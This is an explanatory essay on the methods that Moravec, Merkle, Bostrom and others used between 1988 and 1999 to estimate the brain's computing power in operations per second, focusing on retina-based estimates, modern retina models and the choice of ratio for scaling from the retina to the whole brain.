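# Estimating the Brain's Processing Power: The Methods Used in Forecasts from 1988 to 1999

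## What a processing speed for the brain means

Between 1988 and 1999, several scientists and writers estimated the computing power of the human brain in operations per second, a figure that can be compared with a computer's speed. The best known are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist with an interest in nanotechnology; Carver Mead, a chip designer; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher; and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor. Most of their estimates lie between 10^13 (ten trillion) and 10^17 operations per second, a ten-thousandfold range. An operation is one basic step of computation, but they did not agree on what counts as one.

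Forecasters usually estimated the brain's processing speed to predict when computers would match it. The computing power that a given sum of money buys had been growing for decades, so anyone who could place the brain on the same scale could extend the trend to find the year. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set the price at about $1,000, reasoning that machines with human-like performance make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, and arrived at the 2020s. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made the same kind of calculation starting from the fastest supercomputers.

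The forecasters used three methods. The retina method estimates the computer power needed to match the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and multiplies it by the size of the brain relative to the retina. The synapse-counting method multiplies the number of connections between nerve cells by the average number of signals each carries per second and by the number of operations each signal counts as. The energy method divides the power the brain consumes by the energy of one basic operation, such as a nerve impulse travelling a short distance, which gives the maximum number of operations per second. Merkle (1989) tried all three in a short article, *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, and settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

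### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that carry its signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a review of brain-power estimates for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites this count. The forecasters of the 1990s mostly used a round figure of 100 billion.

A typical neuron has a cell body, a set of short branches that receive signals (dendrites), and one long output fibre (the axon). The axon splits at its far end, and each branch meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a very thin gap. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions unequal inside and out, so the inside of a resting neuron has a negative voltage. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions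 rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike or nerve impulse, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of a chemical that crosses the gap and slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. Neuroscientists summarise the size and direction of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with past activity in both cells.

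Spikes from a given neuron all look much alike, which suggests reading them as the ones and zeros of a digital machine. In *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), the mathematician John von Neumann treated the presence of a spike as a 1 and its absence as a 0. But he cautioned that whether a cell fires may depend on which synapses the incoming spikes reach and how close together they arrive. In that case, he thought, a single neuron does the work of several basic components, and one should count synapses rather than cells.

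The total depends heavily on whether spikes or synaptic events are counted, even when the physiology is the same. A neuron's firing rate is the average number of spikes it sends per second, in hertz (Hz). Moravec notes that a neuron can produce 1,000 spikes in a second, but averages are far lower, and the forecasters' guesses ran from 10 Hz to 200 Hz. At 10 Hz, 10^11 neurons send 10^12 spikes per second. Each spike arrives at every synapse on the axon's branches, and each arrival at a synapse is one synaptic event. If each axon has a few thousand synapses, the brain has several times 10^15 synaptic events per second.

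### Instructions, FLOP/s and bits

One measure of computer speed is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A speed of 100 million MIPS is therefore 10^14 instructions per second. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, which are arithmetic steps such as addition and multiplication on decimal numbers held to a fixed number of significant digits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so a rate in bits per second measures how many such choices a system can settle or transmit each second.

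There is no fixed conversion rate between these units, but one can be worked out for a particular machine. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) did this for the PDP-10, the standard computer of artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories at the time. It ran about one instruction per microsecond, or 1 MIPS. Each instruction selected one of 2^5 operations, one of 2^4 working registers and one of 2^18 memory locations, which makes 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits per instruction, or 27 million bits per second. This figure was too high, because many sequences of instructions give the same result in whatever order they run. Assuming that order never matters, Moravec divided the number of possible outcomes by the number of orderings of a million instructions. In bits, this means subtracting log2(1,000,000!), about 18.5 million, which leaves 8.5 million bits per second. He gave the final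 figure as at most 10^7 bits per second, or ten bits per instruction.

Even that figure holds only for the best possible code. Time-sharing cut it to about 10^6 bits per second for each user, a reasonably efficient high-level language reduced it by another factor of ten, and an interpreted program (one translated step by step as it runs) might get 10^4. So a computer's speed already depends on who programs it and how.

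MIPS ratings have a similar weakness, because some processors use simple instructions and need more of them for the same job. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, raised this against Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), to which the economist Robin Hanson also contributed. Sandberg doubted that MIPS were useful for comparing two very different systems, but accepted the unit for want of a better one. Moravec answered that his benchmark suites usually agreed to within a factor of two. That agreement is reassuring for ordinary computers, but Merkle thought that neither MIPS nor megaflops (millions of FLOP/s) suited the brain. He proposed counting synapse operations, but warned that these are lower-level than the additions in his own retina calculation.

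Moravec got around this difficulty by rating each animal or machine by the speed, in MIPS, of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. On this scale Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, rates 3 million MIPS at chess, because a general-purpose computer would need that speed to process moves as fast as Deep Blue's special chips. The general-purpose part of Deep Blue ran at only 1,000 MIPS. The gap is even larger for humans. Moravec estimated that a computer would need 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second) to mimic a human, but that a human doing general-purpose calculation manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second.

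### Counting events and matching performance

The different units reflect two different questions. The first is how many elementary events, such as spikes or synaptic events, take place in the brain each second, and the second is how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does. The forecasters often switched between these questions without saying so, and the answers can be very far apart.

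The PDP-10 shows how far a count of switching events can exceed the speed at which a computer runs programs. Moravec supposed that its processor consists of 100,000 devices, each able to change state in 100 nanoseconds. Counting switching events gives the machine a potential of 10^12 bits per second, but it could manage only 10^7 when running programs. An engineer replacing a PDP-10 would look for a computer that runs a million instructions per second and would hardly care how often the old one's transistors flipped.

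Carlsmith makes a related point using a bridge analogy. Suppose someone wants to build a bridge across a river with a supply of bricks, and knows of only one such bridge. If that bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is certainly enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If it is steel, the builder can still try to estimate how many bricks would serve the same purpose as the steel. But the builder can't say how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge without first specifying what the equivalence is for.

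The brain's "equivalent computing power" could mean the FLOP/s needed to perform its tasks by any method, to perform them in a brain-like way, or to perform them with a system that realistic training and engineering could find. Carlsmith adds a fourth group of looser analogies with man-made computers. He is not sure which meaning Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind, though he finds some support for the "any method" reading. That reading fits Moravec's remark that his figure, which works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, is probably too low to simulate an actual neuron. Moravec meant the figure for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together.

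In the 1998 exchange, Sandberg estimated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, produces 10^16 spike events per second. He assumed one instruction per event, which gave a figure a hundred times Moravec's. Moravec did not dispute the count, but he rejected counting as a method. He argued that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it," because the amount of primitive switching needed for a useful result varies enormously with how a system is built.

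He was right that an event count does not by itself determine how powerful a computer is needed. The count has to be multiplied by a conversion factor, and Sandberg's "one instruction per event" was a guess, which he defended only as "not unreasonable on dedicated hardware". The true factor could be higher, if a synapse does something complicated with each spike, or much lower, if thousands of spikes carry the same message. Measuring performance directly avoids the conversion but requires a program that does the same job as the piece of brain in question, and in the 1990s there were few candidates outside early vision. Bostrom used both approaches. He took 10^17 from a count of synaptic signals as an upper bound and Moravec's 10^14 as the lower figure, and explained the gap by redundancy in the brain. His 10^17 is a number of bits per second, at five bits per signal, which he relabelled "ops"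 and compared with the speeds of supercomputers.

### Estimates before 1988

Later reviewers list a figure from von Neumann's book, about 10^11 bits per second, as an early estimate of the brain's processing rate. Von Neumann calculated it to estimate how much the nervous system must be able to remember. He supposed that a standard sensory receptor takes in about 14 distinct impressions per second, counted each as one bit, and treated all 10^10 nerve cells (the usual figure then) as receptors, which gives 14 × 10^10 bits per second. Over a life of 60 years, or 2 × 10^9 seconds, this comes to 2.8 × 10^20 bits of memory, assuming nothing is ever truly forgotten. The 10^11 figure is therefore a rate of input, and it gives little indication of how much processing the brain does on that input.

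Von Neumann estimated that neurons were 10^4 to 10^5 times slower than the vacuum tubes and transistors of the day but used 10^8 to 10^9 times less space and energy, so nerve tissue could perform about 10^4 times as many actions for the same volume or power. He distrusted this simple calculation because some steps have to wait for the results of others, which means that many slow components working at once cannot always replace a few fast ones working in sequence. Replacing many slow components with a few fast ones, in turn, usually requires extra memory to hold the intermediate results.

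Moravec began estimating the brain's processing speed in the early 1970s at Stanford, where he was trying to get a PDP-10 to see in three dimensions. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the machine was hopelessly slow even for that. He estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared it with switching in computer circuits, and got roughly 10^12 operations per second, a million times the speed of the PDP-10.

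Moravec's 1976 essay assumes 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change state once per millisecond, which gives 40 × 10^12 bits per second. That is four million times the PDP-10's 10^7, a ratio Moravec rounded to "about a million". A million 1-MIPS machines run 10^12 instructions per second, so 4 × 10^13 bits per second and 10^12 instructions per second can represent much the same estimate. The assumption that every neuron might switch every millisecond is far too high by any later measurement of firing rates, which inflates the estimate, but the calculation also leaves out synapses, which lowers it.

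A more awkward problem, which Moravec partly conceded, is that he measured the brain by its switching and the computer by its programs. If the PDP-10 is also measured by its switching devices, using his hypothetical figure of 10^12 bits per second, the brain's lead falls from a factor of millions to a factor of forty.

Moravec's second argument, an early form of the retina method, did not depend on switching. The optic nerve has a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images per second, and the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation on an image. The visual system therefore performs some 10,000 operations per second, each on a whole million-point image. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, making it 1.6 million times slower. Moravec divided this by ten because a computer can skip work it does not need,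 and put the result at 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, did not accept the conclusion. He thought the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (McCarthy, 1976) argues that the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and that with current ideas even a billion times the power would not guarantee it. McCarthy also argued that if speed were all that was missing, somebody could demonstrate human-level vision in slow motion. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to fully process one picture, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

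The objection is good, and nobody had such a demonstration. The essay contains part of an answer, which is that researchers find working methods by trying many, and they cannot try many when each picture takes two days. McCarthy himself conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

For a long time the increase did not come. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reports that the typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers gave more speed per dollar over that period, but AI researchers moved from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, which cancelled the gains. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, complained that colleagues had stopped mentioning the shortage of computing power, partly from wishful thinking and partly for fear that funders would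 think AI impractical. By the mid-1980s he had decided to make the case again, more carefully, in a book. This time he left the switching count aside and began with the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function physiologists understood fairly well.

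## How much computing the retina does

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) called the retina the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system. The retina was also useful to Moravec because robot-vision researchers had already written programs that did similar work. By comparing the two, he could roughly estimate how many computer instructions were needed to match the work of a given amount of nervous tissue.

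The retina's input and output are still easier to describe clearly than those of any other part of the brain, for practical reasons that Meister (2025) sets out in *The Standard Model of the Retina*. The input is light, and the output is the spikes of the retina's ganglion cells. Researchers can remove the retina from the eye and keep it working in a dish, and they can stimulate its entire input layer by shining a pattern on it.

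### The circuit and its output

Cells called photoreceptors turn light into voltages. Bipolar cells pass these signals on to the ganglion cells, whose fibres run to the brain in the optic nerve. Horizontal cells make sideways links between neighbouring photoreceptors and bipolar cells, and amacrine cells do the same for neighbouring bipolar and ganglion cells. The cell bodies form three layers, with two layers of synapses between them.

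The human retina has roughly 10^8 neurons, most of them photoreceptors, but only about a million ganglion cells, so there are on average a hundred neurons for each fibre of the optic nerve. Most of these neurons communicate through smoothly varying voltages, and only the ganglion cells and some amacrine cells fire spikes. Counting spikes would therefore miss nearly all the computing the retina does before its output stage.

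Much of that work consists of comparing neighbouring points. Mead's *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) quotes the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote in 1868 that a point looks brighter or darker according to how its illumination differs from the average around it, with nearer neighbours counting for more. In this centre-surround computation, the sideways network supplies the average, because voltage spreads through it and fades with distance. The centre and surround cancel out over an evenly lit area but differ at an edge. Computer-vision programs use the same operation, called a Laplacian filter.

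### From a hundred instructions to a billion per second

A small example shows how many instructions a program needs for this. In an image where a dark area of brightness 50 meets a bright area of brightness 100 along a vertical line, the program subtracts the average brightness of each pixel's four nearest neighbours from the pixel's own brightness. A pixel just on the bright side has three neighbours of brightness 100 and one of 50. Their average is 87.5, so the result is +12.5. Just on the dark side, the average is 62.5 and the result is −12.5. Everywhere else the result is zero, so only the edge remains. For each pixel, the program reads five numbers, does three additions, one division and one subtraction, and stores the answer, for a total of 11 instructions.

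Four neighbours make a crude surround, however. A smoother one might cover a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, each with its own weight. For each pixel, the program fetches the value, multiplies it by the weight, adds the product to a running total and moves to the next pixel. At four instructions per pixel, the 25 pixels take 100 instructions. A program can detect motion with about as many instructions by applying such a filter to the difference between two successive images.

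Moravec took his own figure of 100 instructions from experience with robot vision. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, supposes that each fibre of the optic nerve carries the result of one edge or motion detection for its own patch of the image, and that the retina processes about ten images per second. The sum is:

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

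That is 1,000 instructions per second for each fibre and about ten for each neuron in the retina. In 1991 Moravec had compared the same total to the speed of a Cray 2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the 1980s.

The figure of 100 instructions per detection is approximate. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) says a well-coded detection takes "a few hundred" instructions and gives the retina's total as "over 1,000 MIPS". At 300 instructions per detection, the total would be 3,000 MIPS. In the example above, just widening the patch from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9 pixels raises the number of instructions from 100 to 324. Moravec nevertheless kept his estimate for the whole brain at about 100 million MIPS.

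Merkle made a similar calculation in 1989, drawing on a private communication from Tom Binford, a computer-vision researcher. Merkle assumed that a centre-surround computation takes about 100 analog additions (additions of continuous quantities such as voltages) and that each ganglion cell's output requires 100 such computations per second. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so the total is 10^6 × 100 × 100 = 10^10 analog additions per second.

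Both estimates use the same number of fibres and the same number of operations per computation, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from the repetition rate. The units differ, though. In the 5-by-5 example, a program uses four instructions for every addition, so Merkle's total, which counts additions, could correspond to several times 10^10 instructions per second.

Moravec chose ten images per second because people stop seeing successive images as separate at about that rate. But Carlsmith points out that Moravec also acknowledges, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Using 50 instead of ten would raise the total to 5 × 10^9 instructions per second.

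The higher rates look more realistic if the exact timing of spikes matters. Some ganglion cells fire a short burst after a brightening or a dimming, but sooner after a dimming, so the timing of the first spike indicates which occurred. A program that updated ten times a second would blur this difference. Researchers who model ganglion cells often divide time into steps of 10 milliseconds, which matches Merkle's rate of 100 per second. Ten images per second may still be enough for a robot that needs to find the edges of a doorway.

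### What else the retina computes

Both calculations assume that the retina mainly detects edges and motion. Later research showed that it does much more. *Integrated multi-omics single cell atlas of the human retina* (2023) distinguishes over 110 cell types by their gene activity. Meister counts about 40 types of ganglion cell, each the output of its own circuit. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) gives at least 32 types for the mouse and between 23 and 32 for the macaque.

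Some ganglion cells fire when a textured object moves differently from its background, but stay silent when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eye moves. Others respond more strongly to an approaching surface than to a receding one. Some cells fire near the leading edge of an object moving steadily across the retina, even though the delay in the photoreceptors should make them lag behind it. Some respond when the next flash in a regular series fails to appear. The retina also adjusts its sensitivity as light levels vary by a factor of about a billion over a day. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) identifies cells in the mouse retina that respond to particular colour contrasts and so signal changes of scene.

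This list makes Moravec's premise look badly incomplete, but it doesn't follow that his figure is far too low. According to Meister, one fairly simple model explains most of these effects. In the model, each bipolar cell takes a weighted sum of the light at nearby points over the recent past. The connection to the ganglion cell then passes on positive values and blocks negative ones, a step called rectification. Finally, the ganglion cell takes a weighted sum of what gets through:

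ganglion-cell signal = Σ (weight × rectified bipolar signal).

Where necessary, the model adds signals from amacrine cells, which it calculates in the same way.

Rectification takes a program about one instruction, but it changes what the circuit can detect. Suppose light moves from one half of a ganglion cell's field of view to the other, so that one bipolar signal rises by 1 and another falls by 1. If the cell simply added these changes, the sum would be zero and it would not respond. Rectification sets the negative change to zero, so the sum is 1 and the cell fires. This is how some cells respond to textures much finer than their field of view. Different weights and delays make cells sensitive to direction, to approaching objects and to the other features. A program that covers them all needs more filters than Moravec allowed for, but of much the same kind.

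Virgili and Marre think the retina is less well understood. Linear models, which treat a ganglion cell as a weighted sum of light followed by a threshold, work well for many simple laboratory patterns but fail for natural scenes, even in primates. Moving natural scenes seem to require networks with at least three layers. The two assessments are compatible to a degree, since a model can have the right general form even if nobody knows the right weights for natural scenes. But they leave some doubt about how many extra filters would be needed to do everything the retina does.

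How much this matters for the total depends on how common each type of ganglion cell is. In *Cell Atlas of The Human Fovea and Peripheral Retina* (2020), 86% of the human ganglion cells sampled were midget cells, which each respond to a small patch of the image. Another 10% were parasol cells, which are larger and faster. The remaining eight groups each made up 0.1% to 1.6%. Much of the research on exotic types was done in mice, whose retinas differ considerably from ours.

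Midget cells also come close to the plain centre-surround computation. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) recorded from the retinas of marmoset monkeys while showing them a film shifted to mimic eye movements. They compared a linear model with one that also measures how much the brightness varies within the receptive field. For midget cells that respond to darkening, the extra measurement made no difference to how accurately the model predicted responses to the film. It improved the correlation between predicted and recorded firing by about 5% for parasol cells and by 32% for a mixed group of larger cells.

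Midget cells are not perfectly linear. The richer model improved predictions for them by 9% with a flickering checkerboard, and studies of the outer part of the macaque retina have found clear departures from linearity. For ordinary scenes, though, Moravec's description seems to fit most of the million fibres quite well.

### What modern retina models cost

Since the forecasts of the 1990s, researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict ganglion-cell firing directly from the image. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) describes convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every point of an image. Their predictions are nearly as accurate as the variability in a cell's own responses allows. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues later developed a three-layer network of this kind that also reproduces many of the effects described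 above (*Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, 2023).

Carlsmith discusses an earlier version of that network, from 2019. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with recorded salamander responses, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the retina itself. Stephen Baccus, one of its developers, and his colleagues calculated that the network needs about 2 × 10^10 floating-point operations to predict one second of one ganglion cell's activity, which is twenty times Moravec's figure for the entire retina.

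Most of that computation takes place in the first layer, however, which all the cells in the network share. Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025), in *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, describe the input as 40 frames of 50 by 50 pixels, or 100,000 numbers for every prediction. Adding ganglion cells enlarges only the last layer. The network needs 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell with about ten cells, as in a typical experiment, but only about 10^7 with 2,500 cells, one for each pixel. Carlsmith used the lower figure, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells.

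Carlsmith also considered a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from one time step to the next) that Eleanor Batty and colleagues had trained on data from primate cells in 2017. It captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. It performs about 10^5 floating-point operations per 0.83-millisecond step, or roughly 10^8 per second. He was unsure how many cells could share this computation, so he counted the full amount for each cell, which gave a total of 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

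These totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. But the salamander network's computation per cell varies by a factor of about 2,000 depending on how many cells share the network, and the experimenters' set-up, not the retina, determines how many do. Carlsmith gave these estimates little weight, partly because he had no clear idea what running such a model for the whole retina would look like.

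The networks also leave things out. Researchers trained them on a narrow range of small black-and-white images, and predicting each cell separately may miss correlations between cells. The two networks that Carlsmith considered also did not include adaptation to changing light. Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024), in *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks*, have since built biological adaptation into such networks. Adaptation probably adds little computation, since one expert told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can describe it.

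More recent work suggests that much smaller models can do part of the job. Dobek and colleagues rebuilt the convolutional network for the salamander recordings and compared it with networks designed for signals that change continuously over time. The convolutional version had 227,000 to 422,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and reached correlations of 0.57 to 0.59. The best alternative had 49,000 to 60,000 parameters and reached 0.48 to 0.57. On average, this smaller network predicted firing rates more accurately than the convolutional one, but it predicted the timing of the peaks less well. Fewer parameters do not always mean fewer operations, because a convolutional network reuses each parameter many times. Still, a fivefold or larger reduction in size with a modest loss of accuracy suggests that the large networks were not designed to be as small as possible.

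The marmoset models are simpler still, and can be used to estimate roughly how much computing a simple retina program would need. Suppose each receptive field covers 100 pixels, the cell's response depends on the last 40 time steps, and the program updates 100 times per second. For a linear cell, the program multiplies 100 pixels by their weights and adds them up (200 operations), then does the same for the last 40 totals (80 operations). Each cell therefore takes 280 operations per update, or 28,000 FLOP/s. A million such cells would need about 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, only three times Merkle's figure.

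Simulating cells that respond to variation within their receptive field takes more computation, because the program has to filter every pixel over time before it can measure the variation. Each cell requires roughly 9,000 operations per update, or about 10^6 FLOP/s. If a fifth of the million cells need this filtering, the total for the retina rises to about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The estimate depends on the assumed numbers of pixels and time steps, and the simple models do not capture everything that ganglion cells do. But the models account for much of the firing of primate cells under natural conditions, and the estimate is well below the 10^13 FLOP/s for the convolutional network.

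### Reproducing the useful output

Moravec could reply that even this estimate is too high, because predicting when each ganglion cell will fire is harder than supplying a robot with the information it needs to see. His figure was for programs that reproduce what groups of neurons do together. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he adds that imitating every neuron would take more computing, "maybe a lot", because it rules out shortcuts that a programmer could take across the whole group.

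The 9-by-9 filter above allows such a shortcut if its weights follow a bell curve. Instead of multiplying 81 pixels by their weights, the program can filter the image along its rows and then along its columns, which gives exactly the same result with 9 + 9 = 18 multiplications per pixel. At four instructions per multiplication, this reduces the total from 324 instructions to 72, which is below Moravec's original figure of 100.

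Much of the retina's output may also go unused. Meister estimates that the photoreceptors for daylight vision can take in about 10^9 bits per second, while human perception extracts only about ten. If so, most of the computation in a program that reproduced every spike would go to details that never affect what a person sees or does. But the ten bits that matter change from one moment to the next, and the same retina has to supply the different information a person needs to find a dropped key or catch a ball.

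Rare cell types also complicate the argument. In the mouse, one such type of ganglion cell responds to slow movement of the whole image and signals a part of the brain that helps keep the eyes steady. A program that ignored this type would match the output of nearly all the optic nerve's fibres but still leave the animal with unstable vision. Adding the missing filter might take little computation, but the programmer would have to know it was needed.

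Artificial retinas could eventually show how much detail a retina program needs. So far they give very poor vision, mainly because engineers cannot yet connect a device to the individual fibres of the optic nerve. Experts told Carlsmith that computing power is not the limiting factor. With a good connection, researchers could replace an accurate retina program with ones that use less and less computation, and see when the patient's vision began to suffer. This would directly measure the computation needed to produce the retina's useful output, which Moravec had to infer from robot vision.

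## Scaling from the retina to the whole brain

Moravec and Merkle estimated the whole brain's processing power by multiplying their retina figures by a scaling ratio, the factor by which the brain exceeds the retina in neurons, volume or mass. The choice of ratio made a large difference. Moravec kept the retina at 10^9 instructions per second, but his figure for the brain rose from 10^13 in 1988 to 10^14 in 1998 because he changed the ratio. Merkle's estimates ranged from 10^12 to 10^14.

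### The compromise in *Mind Children*

Rounded estimates of the time gave the brain 10^11 neurons and the retina 10^8, a ratio of 1,000. Multiplying the retina's 10^9 instructions per second by 1,000 gives 10^12 for the whole brain. Yet Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) estimated 10^13, ten times as many, and Moravec repeated that figure in 1991 as ten trillion arithmetic operations per second.

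Looking back in 2004, Moravec said that he had extrapolated by neuron count, which would not give this answer. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, describes a different calculation. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. Moravec chose "a compromise factor of 10,000", which is the geometric mean of the two ratios:

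√(1,000 × 100,000) = 10,000, and 10^9 × 10,000 = 10^13 instructions per second.

He gave no reason for thinking that the true figure lay halfway between the estimates based on neurons and on volume. Still, if either basis is right, the compromise is wrong by no more than a factor of ten.

Some readers took 10^14 from the same book. In *Building a brain, revisited*, a message to an online AI discussion group, Nagle (1990) cites pages 64 and 65 for the figure of 10^14 bits per second for a human-equivalent robot. This number probably comes from the book's estimate of 10^13 instructions per second, converted at ten bits per instruction, the rate Moravec worked out for the PDP-10 in 1976. Anyone who reads it as 10^14 calculations per second overstates the book's estimate tenfold and will wrongly think that Moravec's figure stayed the same between 1988 and 1998.

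Nagle did convert the bits, but at 64 per floating-point operation, which gave 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a sixth of Moravec's 10^13. He concluded that roughly 8,000 of a new Motorola chip, each running at 200 million FLOP/s, would match a brain. The whole machine would cost about $32 million, he wrote, though nobody knew how to program it to be intelligent. At ten bits per operation, he would have needed 50,000 chips.

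Merkle scaled from the retina to the brain by neuron count alone. The textbook he used gave a range of 10^10 to 10^12 neurons for the brain, so his ratio of brain to retina ran from 100 to 10,000. Multiplying that ratio by his estimate of 10^10 analog additions per second for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^14 per second for the brain. The middle value of 10^11 neurons gives 10^13, and Merkle remarked on the good agreement with Moravec's estimate.

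The two estimates agree partly by luck, because Merkle's retina figure was ten times Moravec's and his middle ratio was a tenth of Moravec's, so the differences cancelled out. Merkle's range spanned a factor of a hundred only because the number of neurons in the brain was uncertain, and later counts have largely settled that number. With 86 billion neurons, the ratio is 860, which gives 8.6 × 10^12 analog additions per second by Merkle's method and 8.6 × 10^11 instructions per second with Moravec's retina figure.

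### The switch to volume

In 1998 Moravec dropped the compromise and scaled by volume alone. He took the brain's volume as 1,500 cubic centimetres, "about 100,000 times as large as the retina", and so estimated its processing power at 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. He later explained that he used volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

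The dimensions in the 1998 paper do not quite make the brain 100,000 times as large as the retina. The paper describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, which gives a ratio of 30,000. For a ratio of 100,000, the volume would have to be 0.015 cubic centimetres and the area 0.3 square centimetres, a patch about 5.5 millimetres on a side.

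Two years later Moravec gave quite different dimensions for the retina, making it a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide. A disc of that size has a volume of π × 1² × 0.01 = 0.031 cubic centimetres, which makes the ratio of brain to retina volume 48,000. In the article, Moravec scaled by mass, at 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue. A 1,500-gram brain would therefore have 75 million MIPS, which he called "almost 100 million". He also called the extrapolation "risky" and offered it for use until a better one came along.

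Moravec (2009), in *Rise of the Robots*, reconciles the two thicknesses. The retina is half a millimetre thick, but most of that is light-sensing cells, and only a tenth of a millimetre is image-processing circuitry. He says this circuitry weighs 0.02 grams, making the brain 75,000 times heavier. (A disc with the dimensions he gives would weigh about 0.03 grams.) Between 1998 and 2009, the retinal area implied by his figures increased tenfold and the thickness he counted fell fivefold, while his estimate for the brain stayed at about 100 million MIPS.

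Real retinas are much larger than any of these. An adult's retina lines about 70% of the inside of a sphere 22 millimetres across, so its area is roughly 11 square centimetres. Its central part usually measures between 0.2 and 0.3 millimetres thick in optical scans. At 0.25 millimetres, the volume is about 0.27 cubic centimetres and the ratio is only 5,500. If only Moravec's tenth of a millimetre of circuitry counts, the volume is 0.11 cubic centimetres and the ratio is 14,000.

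The table applies each ratio to the same retina figure of 10^9 instructions per second.

| Basis of the ratio | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, 10^11 and 10^8 | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Whole retina, realistic dimensions | 5,500 | 5.5 × 10^12 |
| Moravec's compromise, 1988 | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| Processing layer only, realistic area | 14,000 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
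| One square centimetre, half a millimetre thick | 30,000 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Moravec's dimensions of 2000 | 48,000 | 4.8 × 10^13 |
| Moravec's masses of 2009 | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| Moravec's stated volume ratio, 1998 | 100,000 | 10^14 |

With realistic dimensions, Moravec's volume method gives roughly his figure of 1988, and about a tenth of his figure of 1998.

The larger retina also brings the ratios by neuron count and by volume much closer together. Moravec's original ratios of 1,000 by neuron count and 100,000 by volume imply that the average brain neuron, with its share of the wiring, takes up a hundred times as much space as a retinal one. A volume ratio of 5,500 reduces this to five or six times as much.

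Leaving out the photoreceptors changes this very little if they are excluded from both the neuron count and the volume. In an essay for the website Edge, Moravec wrote that dozens of neurons work on each of the retina's million image points. If that means 30 neurons per point, the retina has 3 × 10^7 processing neurons and the brain has 3,300 times as many. The corresponding ratio by volume is 14,000, about four times higher. In 1988, Moravec chose a figure between the neuron and volume ratios, which differed by a factor of a hundred, and he later adopted the volume ratio. Most of that difference came from underestimating the retina's size.

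### Neurons or volume?

Nobody raised the size of the retina in the published commentary of March 1998, but Sandberg worried more broadly that the retina might be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. It is highly optimised and fairly stereotyped, with much the same circuitry repeated across its surface. It also has to be flat to work, which increases the distances between its cells. The cortex appears to be a dense three-dimensional network and could have significantly more computing power for its size.

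Sandberg then suggested that Moravec had made a trivial error in the scaling. He argued that the volumes of the retina and the brain were not comparable because the tissues differ so much in structure. With 10^11 to 10^12 neurons in the brain and 10^8 in the retina, the ratio should be 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that the estimate of 10^8 MIPS might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small".

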